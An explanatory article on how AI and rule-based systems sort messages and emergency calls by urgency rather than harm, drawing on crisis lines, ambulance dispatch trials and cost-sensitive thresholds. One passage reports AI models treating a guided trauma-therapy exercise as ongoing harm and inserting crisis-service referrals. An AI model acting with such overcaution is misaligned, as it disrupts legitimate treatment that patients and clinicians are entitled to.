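# Detecting urgency and detecting harm when AI sorts messages from people in distress

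## Harm and urgency: two different questions about a message

Social platforms, health services, crisis lines and AI chatbots receive far more messages than their staff can read, so software sorts the messages first. Much of this software is built for content moderation, which means finding posts that break a platform's rules so that the platform can remove them. But some messages come from people in danger, such as a teenager thinking of suicide or a woman whose abusive partner is on his way home. Removing these messages doesn't help the senders, who need somebody to read them in time to act.

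Harm detection means deciding whether a message belongs to a category that a content policy restricts or forbids, such as harassment or self-harm. Urgency detection means deciding how soon someone must act to prevent serious injury, death or abuse. An urgency detector outputs a length of time or, more often in practice, a place in a queue. Hospitals have long judged urgency through triage, sorting people by how soon they need help when staff cannot help everyone at once.

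The usual AI tool for harm detection is a safety filter, a separate model that checks messages to or from an AI system against a list of harm categories. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), most such filters first classify a message as safe or unsafe, then pick a category if it is unsafe. Neither output indicates how soon someone needs to respond. Four invented messages show how much judgements of harm and urgency can differ.

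| Message | Breaks a rule? | Needs a fast response? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm outside his house. When he comes out I'm going to hurt him." | Yes, a threat of violence | Yes, within minutes |
| "People from that country are vermin and shops should turn them away." | Yes, hate speech | No |
| "He's home early. I'm in the bathroom with the kids and the lock is broken. Please don't call me." | No | Yes, within minutes |
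| "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" | No | No |

The message from the bathroom is the hard one. It contains no threat, insult or forbidden subject, so a safety filter that lets it through is correct by its own standard. But the message also contains an instruction not to call, which a responder has to see and a category label would leave out.

People most easily confuse the two tasks when a message is about self-harm, because policies commonly list self-harm as a category of harm and because someone writing about it may be in immediate danger. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, point out that "suicide content detection" can mean grading how harmful a text is to its readers, which is a publisher's concern, or grading the risk to its author. A post that encourages strangers to hurt themselves ranks high for harm to readers but may reveal little about the risk to its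 author.

For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues had mental health professionals label 600 Reddit posts by type of crisis and mark each crisis as ongoing or past, because timing affects how urgently anyone should intervene. Of the 484 crisis labels in this test set, 209 (43%) were past. A detector that found all 484 would detect harm perfectly but would still send staff to many events that are over. Ongoing crises also vary in urgency, since they include both a wish to be dead that has lasted for years and a plan for tonight. The annotators labelled only the poster's own experiences, so a message about a friend in danger gets no crisis label, though a dispatcher would want to see it at once.

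The severity of a message does not establish its urgency. Krishnan and colleagues use a four-level scale whose top level includes both past and imminent suicide attempts. Some very distressing text also requires no emergency response. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a guided therapy exercise that revisits the memory of a sexual assault. One AI model treated the memory as harm in progress, and another introduced a route to crisis services, which risks disrupting the treatment.

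### Counting the errors

If a service receives 100,000 messages and 200 are urgent, the base rate, or share of true cases among all messages, is 0.2%. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95% of true cases, so it would find 190 of the urgent messages and miss 10. If it also has a specificity of 99%, it leaves 99% of non-cases unflagged, so it would raise false alarms on 1% of the other 99,800 messages, or 998. Reviewers would therefore get 1,188 flags, of which 190, or 16%, would be real. This percentage is the positive predictive value.

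Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The detector classifies 98.99% of the messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% correctly and miss all 200 people.

The low predictive value comes mostly from the base rate. If half the messages in a batch are urgent, 99% of the same detector's flags are correct. If only 20 in 100,000 are urgent, about 2% are correct. Test sets are often closer to the half-and-half batch. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), whose crisis categories include abuse and neglect, uses a test set of 900 crisis messages and 900 routine ones. Such a set is suitable for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but a predictive value calculated from it does not apply to a live stream of messages.

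Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found the same effect in practice. They pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Specificity was high, at 91–95%, but positive predictive value was only 6–17%. They then took a hypothetical algorithm that flags true cases at ten times the rate of non-cases and applied it to populations with different base rates. Its predictive value was 0.1% where the outcome was rarest, 17% at a middling base rate and 66% where it was most common. (The invented detector above has a ratio of 95 rather than ten, so that example assumes a much better detector.) Predictive value depends on the base rate in message sorting too, but the accuracy figures from these studies don't carry over, because the algorithms mostly forecast events weeks or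 months ahead from health records rather than recognise pleas for help in messages.

Yes-or-no measures also fit badly when a service sorts cases into several levels. Hospitals use the terms under-triage, for giving a case a lower urgency than it needs, and over-triage, for giving it a higher one. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both across 5.3 million emergency department visits in California, where nurses had rated each patient on a five-level scale. The researchers judged each rating by what happened next. For example, a visit counted as under-triage if a patient rated at the middle level went on to need a life-saving intervention. By this measure, the nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%.

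Although the overall rate of under-triage was 3.3%, sensitivity for critical illness was only 66%. Critically ill patients are a small part of all visits, so a department can miss a third of them and still have a low overall rate. Similarly, a single error rate for all the messages a service receives can hide a high miss rate among the most serious ones.

### The order of the queue

None of these measures accounts for how long people wait. If reviewers together clear 60 of the 1,188 flagged messages an hour, reading them all takes almost 20 hours. Some of the 190 people will wait nearly that long if the messages are in no particular order. If a ranking puts all 190 in the first 400, reviewers reach the last of them in under 7 hours. The detector's sensitivity, specificity and predictive value are identical in both cases because it has flagged the same messages, so only a measure that takes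 account of reading time would differ between the two orders.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate the effect of such reordering. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration and wrote about medical scans, but their framework applies to any software that moves flagged cases forward. In their simplest model, a single radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. With the software, the radiologist stops reading the current scan to read any flagged one immediately.

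In the model, if a reader can handle 60 cases an hour and is busy 90% of the time, each case waits 9 minutes on average. If software flags a fifth of the cases, those wait about 13 seconds and the rest wait about 11 minutes, so a person the detector misses waits longer than she would have without it. If the reader is busy only 30% of the time, the ordinary wait is 26 seconds and flagging can save little time. Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage software generally helps most where staff are few and busy. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) reports that time savings in real hospitals also varied with how the radiologists organised their work.

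Moving one group forward moves others back, and some of them may be in danger too. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) examines this problem for hospitals that run several detectors, each for one disease. One arrangement it models ranks the diseases by how time-sensitive they are, so the most urgent flags come first whichever device raised them. Message services have the same problem. A service that puts every suicide flag first, whatever its timing, may make the woman in the bathroom wait longer.

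### When to escalate

Escalation means passing a case to a person or service able to act on it. Whether to escalate a given message depends on two costs: *C_FP*, the cost of a false alarm, and *C_FN*, the cost of a miss. If *p* is the probability that the message is an emergency, leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C_FN*, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

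*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

This is the standard rule of cost-sensitive learning, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. A service that follows the rule will rightly escalate messages that are very probably not emergencies. For messages at the threshold, staff will read about 50 to find one emergency.

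For urgent messages, though, *C_FN* depends on how long the person waits. If someone needs help within the hour and her message sits in a queue for six, the delay harms her as much as missing the message would. In *Police Response Time and Injury Outcomes*, DeAngelo, Toger and Weisburd (2020) found that slower police responses lead to more injuries, with the effect concentrated among female callers. They suggest that faster responses could reduce injuries from domestic violence.

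Delay has a different effect on posts that break a platform's rules. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe a simulator that Facebook built for its moderation queues, in which the harm of a violating post depends on how many people view it. A hateful post that nobody opens overnight has done little damage by morning. The message from the bathroom is meant for one reader, and the danger of leaving it unanswered grows by the minute whether or not anyone opens it.

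A detector therefore has to estimate how soon help is needed as well as how likely an emergency is. Suppose two messages each have a 1% chance of being an emergency. If the first is real, help tomorrow would do, and leaving it in the ordinary queue would be ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for sending it to a person is then 9%, so it stays in the queue. If the second is real, the sender needs help within the hour, and leaving it would be 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is 0.5%, so it goes to a person now. Elkan allowed for error costs that vary from case to case, using the example of card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The bank can read that amount off the transaction, but a message from a frightened person rarely comes with a deadline, so the detector has to estimate one from the words.

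Besides taking a minute to read, a false alarm delays every message behind it. Staff also tend to respond less to alarms when many are false, a problem known as alert fatigue. Added work has an especially large effect when a queue is near its limit. In one worked example from Makhijani and colleagues, a change that raised reviewers' workload from 96.4% to 99.6% of their available hours increased the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. A lower threshold therefore helps the people it newly catches but delays help for everyone already waiting. The simple rule leaves out this delay because it treats each message alone. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) presents a model that includes a separate loss for delay in a congested human review queue.

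The rule also requires *p* to be a real probability, and safety filters' scores often aren't. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues tested nine filters on twelve datasets and found them overconfident. The filter that did best at judging users' messages had an average gap of 14 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Corrections after training reduced the problem.

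Training data can distort the scores further. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of urgent and ordinary messages, and it gives a new message a 90% chance of being urgent. If only 0.2% of messages in the actual stream are urgent, Elkan's correction for a change in base rate lowers that 90% to 1.8%, just under the 2% threshold. His proof assumes that only the base rate has changed, which is doubtful for a detector trained on public forum posts and used on private chats.

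Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe a method that tries different thresholds on examples with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. With this method, the scores only have to put the messages in the right order, even if they aren't accurate probabilities.

### One detector or two

One position on how to build such a system is that urgency is a separate task that needs its own labels (the answers attached to training and test examples) and its own measures, including waiting time. The other is that one good detector with graded output can serve both purposes if each service sets a suitable threshold. Elkan's advice is closer to the second position. He recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then working out the best decisions from its probabilities and how bad each kind of error would be.

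A threshold determines how far down a ranked list the service escalates messages, but it cannot change their order. If a detector scores the message from the bathroom below ten thousand insults, the service has to escalate all of those insults to reach it. The case for using one detector therefore holds only if its scores already reflect how soon each message needs a response.

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for separate training. The researchers had language models sort a doctor's inbox by comparing patients' messages two at a time and choosing the more urgent. Training small models on urgency comparisons raised their sorting scores by 15 to 16 points over untrained models of the same size, and one of them beat a general model fifteen times as large. The urgency labels are a weak point. The researchers knew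 of no accepted urgency standard outside emergency medicine, so they made a six-level scale with clinicians. For most messages, a language model then inferred the level from a clinician's reply, treating advice to go to an emergency department as the most urgent.

If people cannot agree on how urgent a message is, labeling urgency separately from harm will not help much. In a trial round of 60 posts for *CRADLE Bench*, two experts' agreement on whether a post described ongoing domestic violence was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Byun and colleagues found perfect agreement on some other ongoing crises, but with so few posts, both figures are uncertain.

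Krishnan and colleagues offer evidence for both sides. They took 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity, and compared OpenAI's moderation service with general language models given a written clinical rubric. Their main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a number from 0 to 1. At separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, the moderation service scored 0.860, slightly above the best general model. Across all four levels it scored only 0.395, largely because it put too many posts in the top level, while the best general model scored 0.562. No choice of thresholds would have fully recovered the four levels from the harm detector's output. But the general model did better using only the written rubric, without any training on urgency.

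It is uncertain how much the instructions contributed. The same psychiatrist wrote the rubric and the prompt and labelled the posts, which favours the models that received his prompt. The comparison also changes both the system and the question, so it can't separate their effects. Krishnan and colleagues identify the missing test, which is to give the same general models a prompt without definitions and see how much of the advantage remains.

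A design in between keeps a broad detector and adds a second check. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which the software first detects signs of risk, and a separate gate then tests whether they meet clinical criteria for escalation before any crisis response goes out. The gate can stop a false alarm, but it can't recover a message that the first detector missed. If that detector looks only for forbidden content, the message from the bathroom never reaches the gate.

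## Ambulance dispatch: recognising cardiac arrest during the call

Emergency medical call-takers judge urgency from the caller's words, and the caller is often a frightened relative rather than the patient. Ambulance crews and hospitals soon find out what was wrong, so researchers can check the call-taker's judgement against the patient's condition. They can also check whether software would have judged better, and whether staff act on its alerts.

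### How a call becomes a priority

Call-takers usually follow a protocol that sets out which questions to ask and links the answers to a level of response. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that nurses use in two regions of central Sweden. A rule-based program structures the interview and produces a priority. Priority 1 brings an ambulance with lights and sirens, priority 2 brings one without them, and the remaining callers are referred to other care. In Copenhagen, according to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, medical dispatchers assess the urgency of each call, and technical dispatchers then send vehicles to match.

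The dispatcher's questions matter because callers often describe an emergency without naming it. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of ambulance calls in England, groups phrases such as "taking the odd breath" and "I can't tell if he's breathing" under ineffective breathing. A safety filter would rightly pass both phrases, but a dispatcher who hears either one needs to find out at once whether the patient is conscious.

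Dispatch services accept some over-triage so that they miss fewer critically ill people. But an ambulance speeding to a minor complaint may be unable to answer a critical call, as the Finnish study *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* points out. For injured patients assessed by crews in the field, the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee recommends rates of 30–50% for over-triage and 5–10% for under-triage. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* cites those figures and notes that experts have not agreed on equivalent rates for medical dispatch. The centre it examines had 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage.

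Other centres report very different rates. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) found a median of 10.0% over-triage and 1.5% under-triage in Novara, Italy. Ambulance systems differ, and researchers disagree about whether to judge a priority by the crew's findings or the hospital's, so these rates don't show that Novara's call-takers were better. A high rate of over-triage doesn't guarantee safety either. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, cites a helicopter service with 44% over-triage and 20% under-triage.

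Researchers can also work backwards from deaths. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* describes a study of people who died on the same day as an emergency call that the dispatcher had not rated acute. The investigators judged none of the deaths definitely preventable, but thought a higher rating might have prevented 12% of them. A service can do this analysis only if it learns what happened to the people it ranked low.

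### The Copenhagen detector

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops beating effectively and the patient loses consciousness. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that each minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of resuscitation, and that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can teach the caller to give compressions (CPR) before the ambulance arrives, but dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests.

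Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested whether software could recognise cardiac arrest better than dispatchers. They used recordings of 108,607 emergency calls that Copenhagen's dispatch centre received in 2014, of which 918 (0.8%) concerned a cardiac arrest. Software from the Danish company Corti converted the audio into a textual form, then used that to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The researchers trained and tested the software on separate portions of the recordings.

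The labels came from the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which records confirmed cases. Labels based on dispatchers' decisions would have trained the software to treat every arrest that a dispatcher missed as harmless. The analysis left out patients whose hearts stopped in front of the ambulance crew, because there was no arrest to recognise during the call. It also left out calls where someone had started CPR before phoning, because the caller already knew about the arrest.

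The software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3% compared with 98.8%. Because arrests were so rare, only 20.9% of the calls it flagged were arrests, compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers.

Blomberg and colleagues also measured time to recognition, from when someone answers the call until the dispatcher or caller mentions a cardiac arrest or the need for CPR or a defibrillator. The median was 54 seconds for dispatchers and 44 for the software. In calls where both recognised the arrest, the software was 26 seconds faster on average, because some dispatchers took far longer than usual. The 10-second difference in medians is meaningful by the standards of the American Heart Association, which recommends that a high-performing service send help within 60 seconds and treats 120 as the minimum acceptable standard.

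The accuracy figures are less reliable than the times. The software gave its yes-or-no answer at the end of each recording, so some correct answers may have relied on words spoken too late to be useful. The researchers also had to estimate dispatchers' false alarms by searching the call logs for terms such as "CPR" and "lifeless".

The software found 117 arrests that dispatchers missed, while dispatchers found only 10 that the software missed. Compared with the arrests that dispatchers recognised, the 117 more often involved a caller who couldn't reach the patient and a dispatcher who hadn't asked about consciousness. More surprisingly, someone had seen the collapse in 61% of the 117, compared with 49% of the recognised arrests. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that gasping is the reason. It occurs in about 55% of witnessed arrests and may delay or prevent recognition because it can be mistaken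 for breathing.

### Testing the alerts on live calls

Better detection helps patients only if it changes what the dispatcher does. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The same software analysed 169,049 live calls but missed another quarter of calls because the servers were too small. It updated its estimate of the probability of an arrest every second. Whenever the estimate passed a threshold, the software was randomly assigned either to show the dispatcher an alert or only to log it.

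The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded 4,588, mostly because the registry showed no cardiac arrest. The main comparison therefore covers 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the software had flagged.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Mean time to the software's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
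| Mean time to dispatcher's recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The Copenhagen software worked about as well on live calls as on the old recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. The dispatchers' sensitivity over the same period was lower, at 77.5%. The trial also measured whether dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest and acted on it, and found little change in either. Content moderation tests usually measure only the software's accuracy. Liu and colleagues' tests of safety filters, for example, did not follow what any reviewer did with the results.

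The table also shows problems after recognition. Among the 318 patients whose dispatcher saw an alert, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests and gave no CPR instructions for at least 90 that they did recognise. Some of those callers may have been unable to help. The average delay between recognition and instructions was also longer than the 20 seconds between the software's alert and the dispatcher's recognition. A faster detector would not have shortened the delay before instructions. The trial did not test whether the alerts affected survival.

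### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the software hid the alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared, so showing it saved about two seconds.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more training. Protocol required dispatchers who saw an alert to check again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, but they could then dismiss it. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, say a lack of trust may explain why dispatchers so seldom acted on alerts. More than 80% of alerts were false, and they came with no reason or confidence level, so dispatchers couldn't easily tell which were correct.

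The trial's design also left little room for improvement. It included only arrests that the software had flagged, which left out many of the hardest calls, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests it included. The researchers chose the number of patients to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, which would have required a recognition rate above 100%. The observed gain was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 7), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Dispatchers may also have learned from alerts on earlier calls, which would have improved their performance when the alert was hidden.

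Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens (an increase of 2.7%), or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest. Under Elkan's rule, obeying every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily, and many people would agree that it is.

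But the cost rule assumes that every escalation leads to action, and in Copenhagen a dispatcher had to believe the alert before acting on it. If frequent alerts lead dispatchers to ignore them (alert fatigue), lowering the threshold can reduce the number of patients who benefit, even as the detector becomes more sensitive. A service choosing a threshold therefore has to measure how staff respond at each threshold as well as the detector's error rates. The Copenhagen trial did not test how responses varied with the threshold.

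### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues, which ran from 2021 to 2024, tested a form of urgency detection closer to sorting a message queue. When one ambulance became free and several priority 2 patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk.

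The researchers had no registry of urgent patients to supply labels, so they trained the software on four stand-ins for urgency: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. They judged the dispatchers' choices by a different measure, an early warning score calculated from the patient's first recorded vital signs, such as pulse and temperature. This reduced the risk that the software would score well merely by matching the outcomes it was trained to predict, and the risk that the priority a patient received would affect the measure used to judge that priority.

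The first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score in 68.3% of cases when dispatchers had the software's help, and in 62.5% when they didn't. Random choice would have achieved 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500. They warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the random assignment when it didn't give them the software's advice.

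The software did change dispatchers' choices, though. They chose the patient it ranked highest 54.0% of the time without seeing its advice, and 80.9% of the time when they could see it. Following the advice every time would have raised the share of correct choices only to 72.2%. A fairly accurate detector barely changed what staff did in Copenhagen, while a much less accurate one changed many decisions in Sweden. One likely reason is that the Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose a patient, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared unasked in the middle of a conversation and was usually wrong.

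The Swedish result also casts doubt on one remedy proposed for Copenhagen, which is to show dispatchers how confident the software is. The Swedish screen showed whether the software had high or low confidence in each choice. High-confidence choices were correct more often (78.5%, against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed them about as often as low-confidence ones (81.7% and 80.3%).

### What newer evidence adds

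*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. The Swedish and Danish trials are still the only two randomised trials among them. Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and have some concerns about the Danish one. Another 11 studies developed models on past data, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether the model's probabilities were accurate.

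One model in the review assigned the right urgency level in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It over-triaged fewer cases than the specialists but under-triaged more (8.1%, compared with 6.7%).

The review also covers two evaluations of cardiac arrest detectors already in use. In one, the software recognised arrests in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The other examined the software's errors. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Average sensitivity can therefore hide much worse performance for callers who don't speak the local language well.

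Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of possible bias related to accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called for the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. According to EMS1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026), city officials were also considering whether to track ambulance waits.

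AI use in American emergency call centres is spreading faster than trials of its effects. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, drew on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals and reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents favoured starting with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, where a mistake is less likely to delay an ambulance.

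### Where the comparison with distress messages weakens

Every cardiac arrest needs help immediately, so software that detects an arrest has also detected an urgent case. The Copenhagen results therefore don't settle whether urgency needs a separate detector when a category, such as suicidal thoughts, includes both emergencies and cases that can wait. The Swedish software had to make that distinction, and its accuracy was modest even with a nurse's structured interview to work from. A message service may have to rank messages using only a few lines of text, with no chance to ask a question first.

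The larger difference is in confirming the answer. An ambulance crew can establish that a patient's heart has stopped, and successful resuscitation doesn't change the fact that it did. Suicidal intent often leaves no such evidence. If a counsellor replies to a message and the sender survives, the reply may have prevented a death, or the sender may never have been about to act. A death doesn't settle the matter either, since the person may have formed the intention after writing. (Predicting suicide has limits of its own, which the crisis line case takes up.)

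The Copenhagen software could learn from cardiac arrests that dispatchers had missed, since the registry recorded those too. Developers of suicide detectors often have to rely on labels from people who read the messages. If every reader misses the danger in a message, it is labelled safe in the training data, and a test using the same readers' labels will count the detector's failure to flag it as correct.

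## Crisis Text Line: putting people at imminent risk first in the queue

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. In 2025 they supported more than 1.5 million conversations, according to Crisis Text Line (2026). When more people write than the volunteers can answer, software orders the queue using each person's opening messages. The software learns from labels the line's counsellors supply, so the order depends heavily on how they judge imminent risk, the risk that someone will come to serious harm very soon.

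### How counsellors judge imminent risk

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres in the United States, has written rules for this judgement. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. A supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages by text, because someone who has already harmed themselves may need help before the conversation can continue.

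If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor asks about desire (wanting to die), intent (meaning to act on it), capability (being able to act on it) and buffers, such as ties to other people. The guide defines imminent risk as a close connection in time between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. A counsellor may conclude that risk is imminent when the person states both desire and intent and has the capability.

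Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) explain in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* that suicidal desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk if intent or capability is missing. They add that buffers may determine whether a person is at imminent risk when desire and only one of the other two are present, but may make no difference when all three are. They knew of no study that had tested how well these factors identify people at imminent risk.

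The 988 definition uses the phrase "very near future" without giving a number of hours, but Crisis Text Line does give one. Its 2017 post, *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, defines imminent risk as having thoughts of suicide, a specific plan, access to the means and a time frame of 24 hours or less. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which studied the line's conversations from 2017 to 2022, reports a time frame of 48 hours. A texter with a plan for tomorrow night could count as at imminent risk under the 48-hour limit but not the 24-hour one.

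Centres also differ in how often they send emergency services. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, cites a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007 in which one centre sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The centres may have had different callers, but Drapeau, who directs research at the organisation that runs 988, also thinks the definition leaves too much to each counsellor's judgement. If developers used dispatches as labels, a detector trained on the first centre's calls would probably flag far fewer calls as emergencies than one trained on the second's.

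### Sending help without consent

Under the 988 policy, counsellors must first work with the person on the least invasive step that will keep them safe. They may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety after attempts at less invasive options, or when a suicide attempt is in progress. A supervisor must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

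Gould and colleagues collected reports on 491 calls that counsellors at eight centres had judged to involve imminent risk. The counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of the calls and without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%. They judged a rescue unnecessary on 39.1% because the risk had fallen enough during the call. More than half of the calls therefore led to no dispatch, and a detector trained only on dispatches would treat all of those callers as non-urgent.

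In the network-wide data Drapeau compiled, counsellors judged about 3% of answered calls to involve imminent risk and sent emergency services for about 2%. Both figures are rough because centres record these cases differently.

Staff can send emergency services too rarely or too often. Drapeau describes an early study of American crisis centres in which observers listened to 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress, and the centres sent emergency services in only six of them. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to interventions without consent. Fear of such interventions may keep people from seeking help. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police.

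A software flag can lead to two very different actions. Wrongly moving someone to the front of Crisis Text Line's queue makes other texters wait a little longer, while wrongly sending the police may harm the person and discourage others from writing. Under Elkan's rule, the first decision should have a low threshold and the second a much higher one. Crisis Text Line separates the two decisions. Software orders the queue, then a counsellor talks to the person, and a supervisor decides whether to call emergency services.

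### From fifty words to a trained model

According to *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* (Wallace, 2016), counsellors at first read the waiting messages and chose whom to answer. The line's first automatic rule was a list of 50 words that staff had picked largely by instinct. If any appeared in someone's opening messages, the software marked the conversation "code orange" and moved it to the top of the queue. The rule flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, because the denial contained a listed word. It also missed people who described what they were about to do in words that weren't on the list.

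The replacement, which Crisis Text Line described in its 2017 post, was a model trained on past conversations. Its input was a texter's first few messages. The line's chief data scientist told Caring Magazine that a related version used three. The label came from a survey in which the counsellor recorded, after the conversation, whether the texter had turned out to be at high risk. The model therefore learned to predict from the opening messages what a counsellor would find out later by asking, information that a rater who saw only those messages couldn't have supplied.

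The model then scored words and short phrases by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things go together. For a phrase *w*, the score is

PMI = log₂ [ *P*(high risk given *w*) / *P*(high risk) ]

Suppose 2% of all conversations are high-risk. If 10% of conversations containing a certain phrase are high-risk, those conversations are five times as likely to be high-risk as the average conversation, and the phrase scores about 2.3. A phrase found equally often in high-risk and other conversations scores zero, however alarming it sounds. Crisis Text Line's post does not explain how the model combined the scores of several phrases into one prediction.

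By 2016, counsellors no longer saw the queue. They clicked a button marked "Help Another Texter", and the system connected them to the person it ranked as most urgent. Wallace reports that conversations marked code orange were nine times more likely than others to end with a counsellor contacting emergency services. Overall waiting times fell by roughly 30% because counsellors had stopped reading through the whole queue. Automation would have produced this reduction even if the ranking had been poor.

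The ninefold difference is good evidence that the flags were related to urgency, but it does not show how many flags were correct. If 1 in 500 unflagged conversations led to an emergency call, then 9 in 500 flagged conversations would, which is less than 2%.

### Why "suicide" is a weak signal

*Detecting Crisis*, a later post by Crisis Text Line, reports that many words indicated high risk more strongly than "suicide" did, including words that name a means of suicide. One likely reason is that people use "suicide" in many situations, such as mourning a friend, describing an attempt years ago or denying any wish to die. Someone who names a means in an opening message is more likely to have a plan and access to that means, both of which counsellors ask about when judging imminent risk.

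Low and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole conversations. They trained a model to distinguish conversations that ended in an emergency intervention from those in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or time frame. References to means contributed most to its predictions, about 27 times as much as general suicidal language. This is partly circular, because the researchers chose a comparison group without access to means. Counsellors also ask suicidal texters about means, which brings such words into the conversation.

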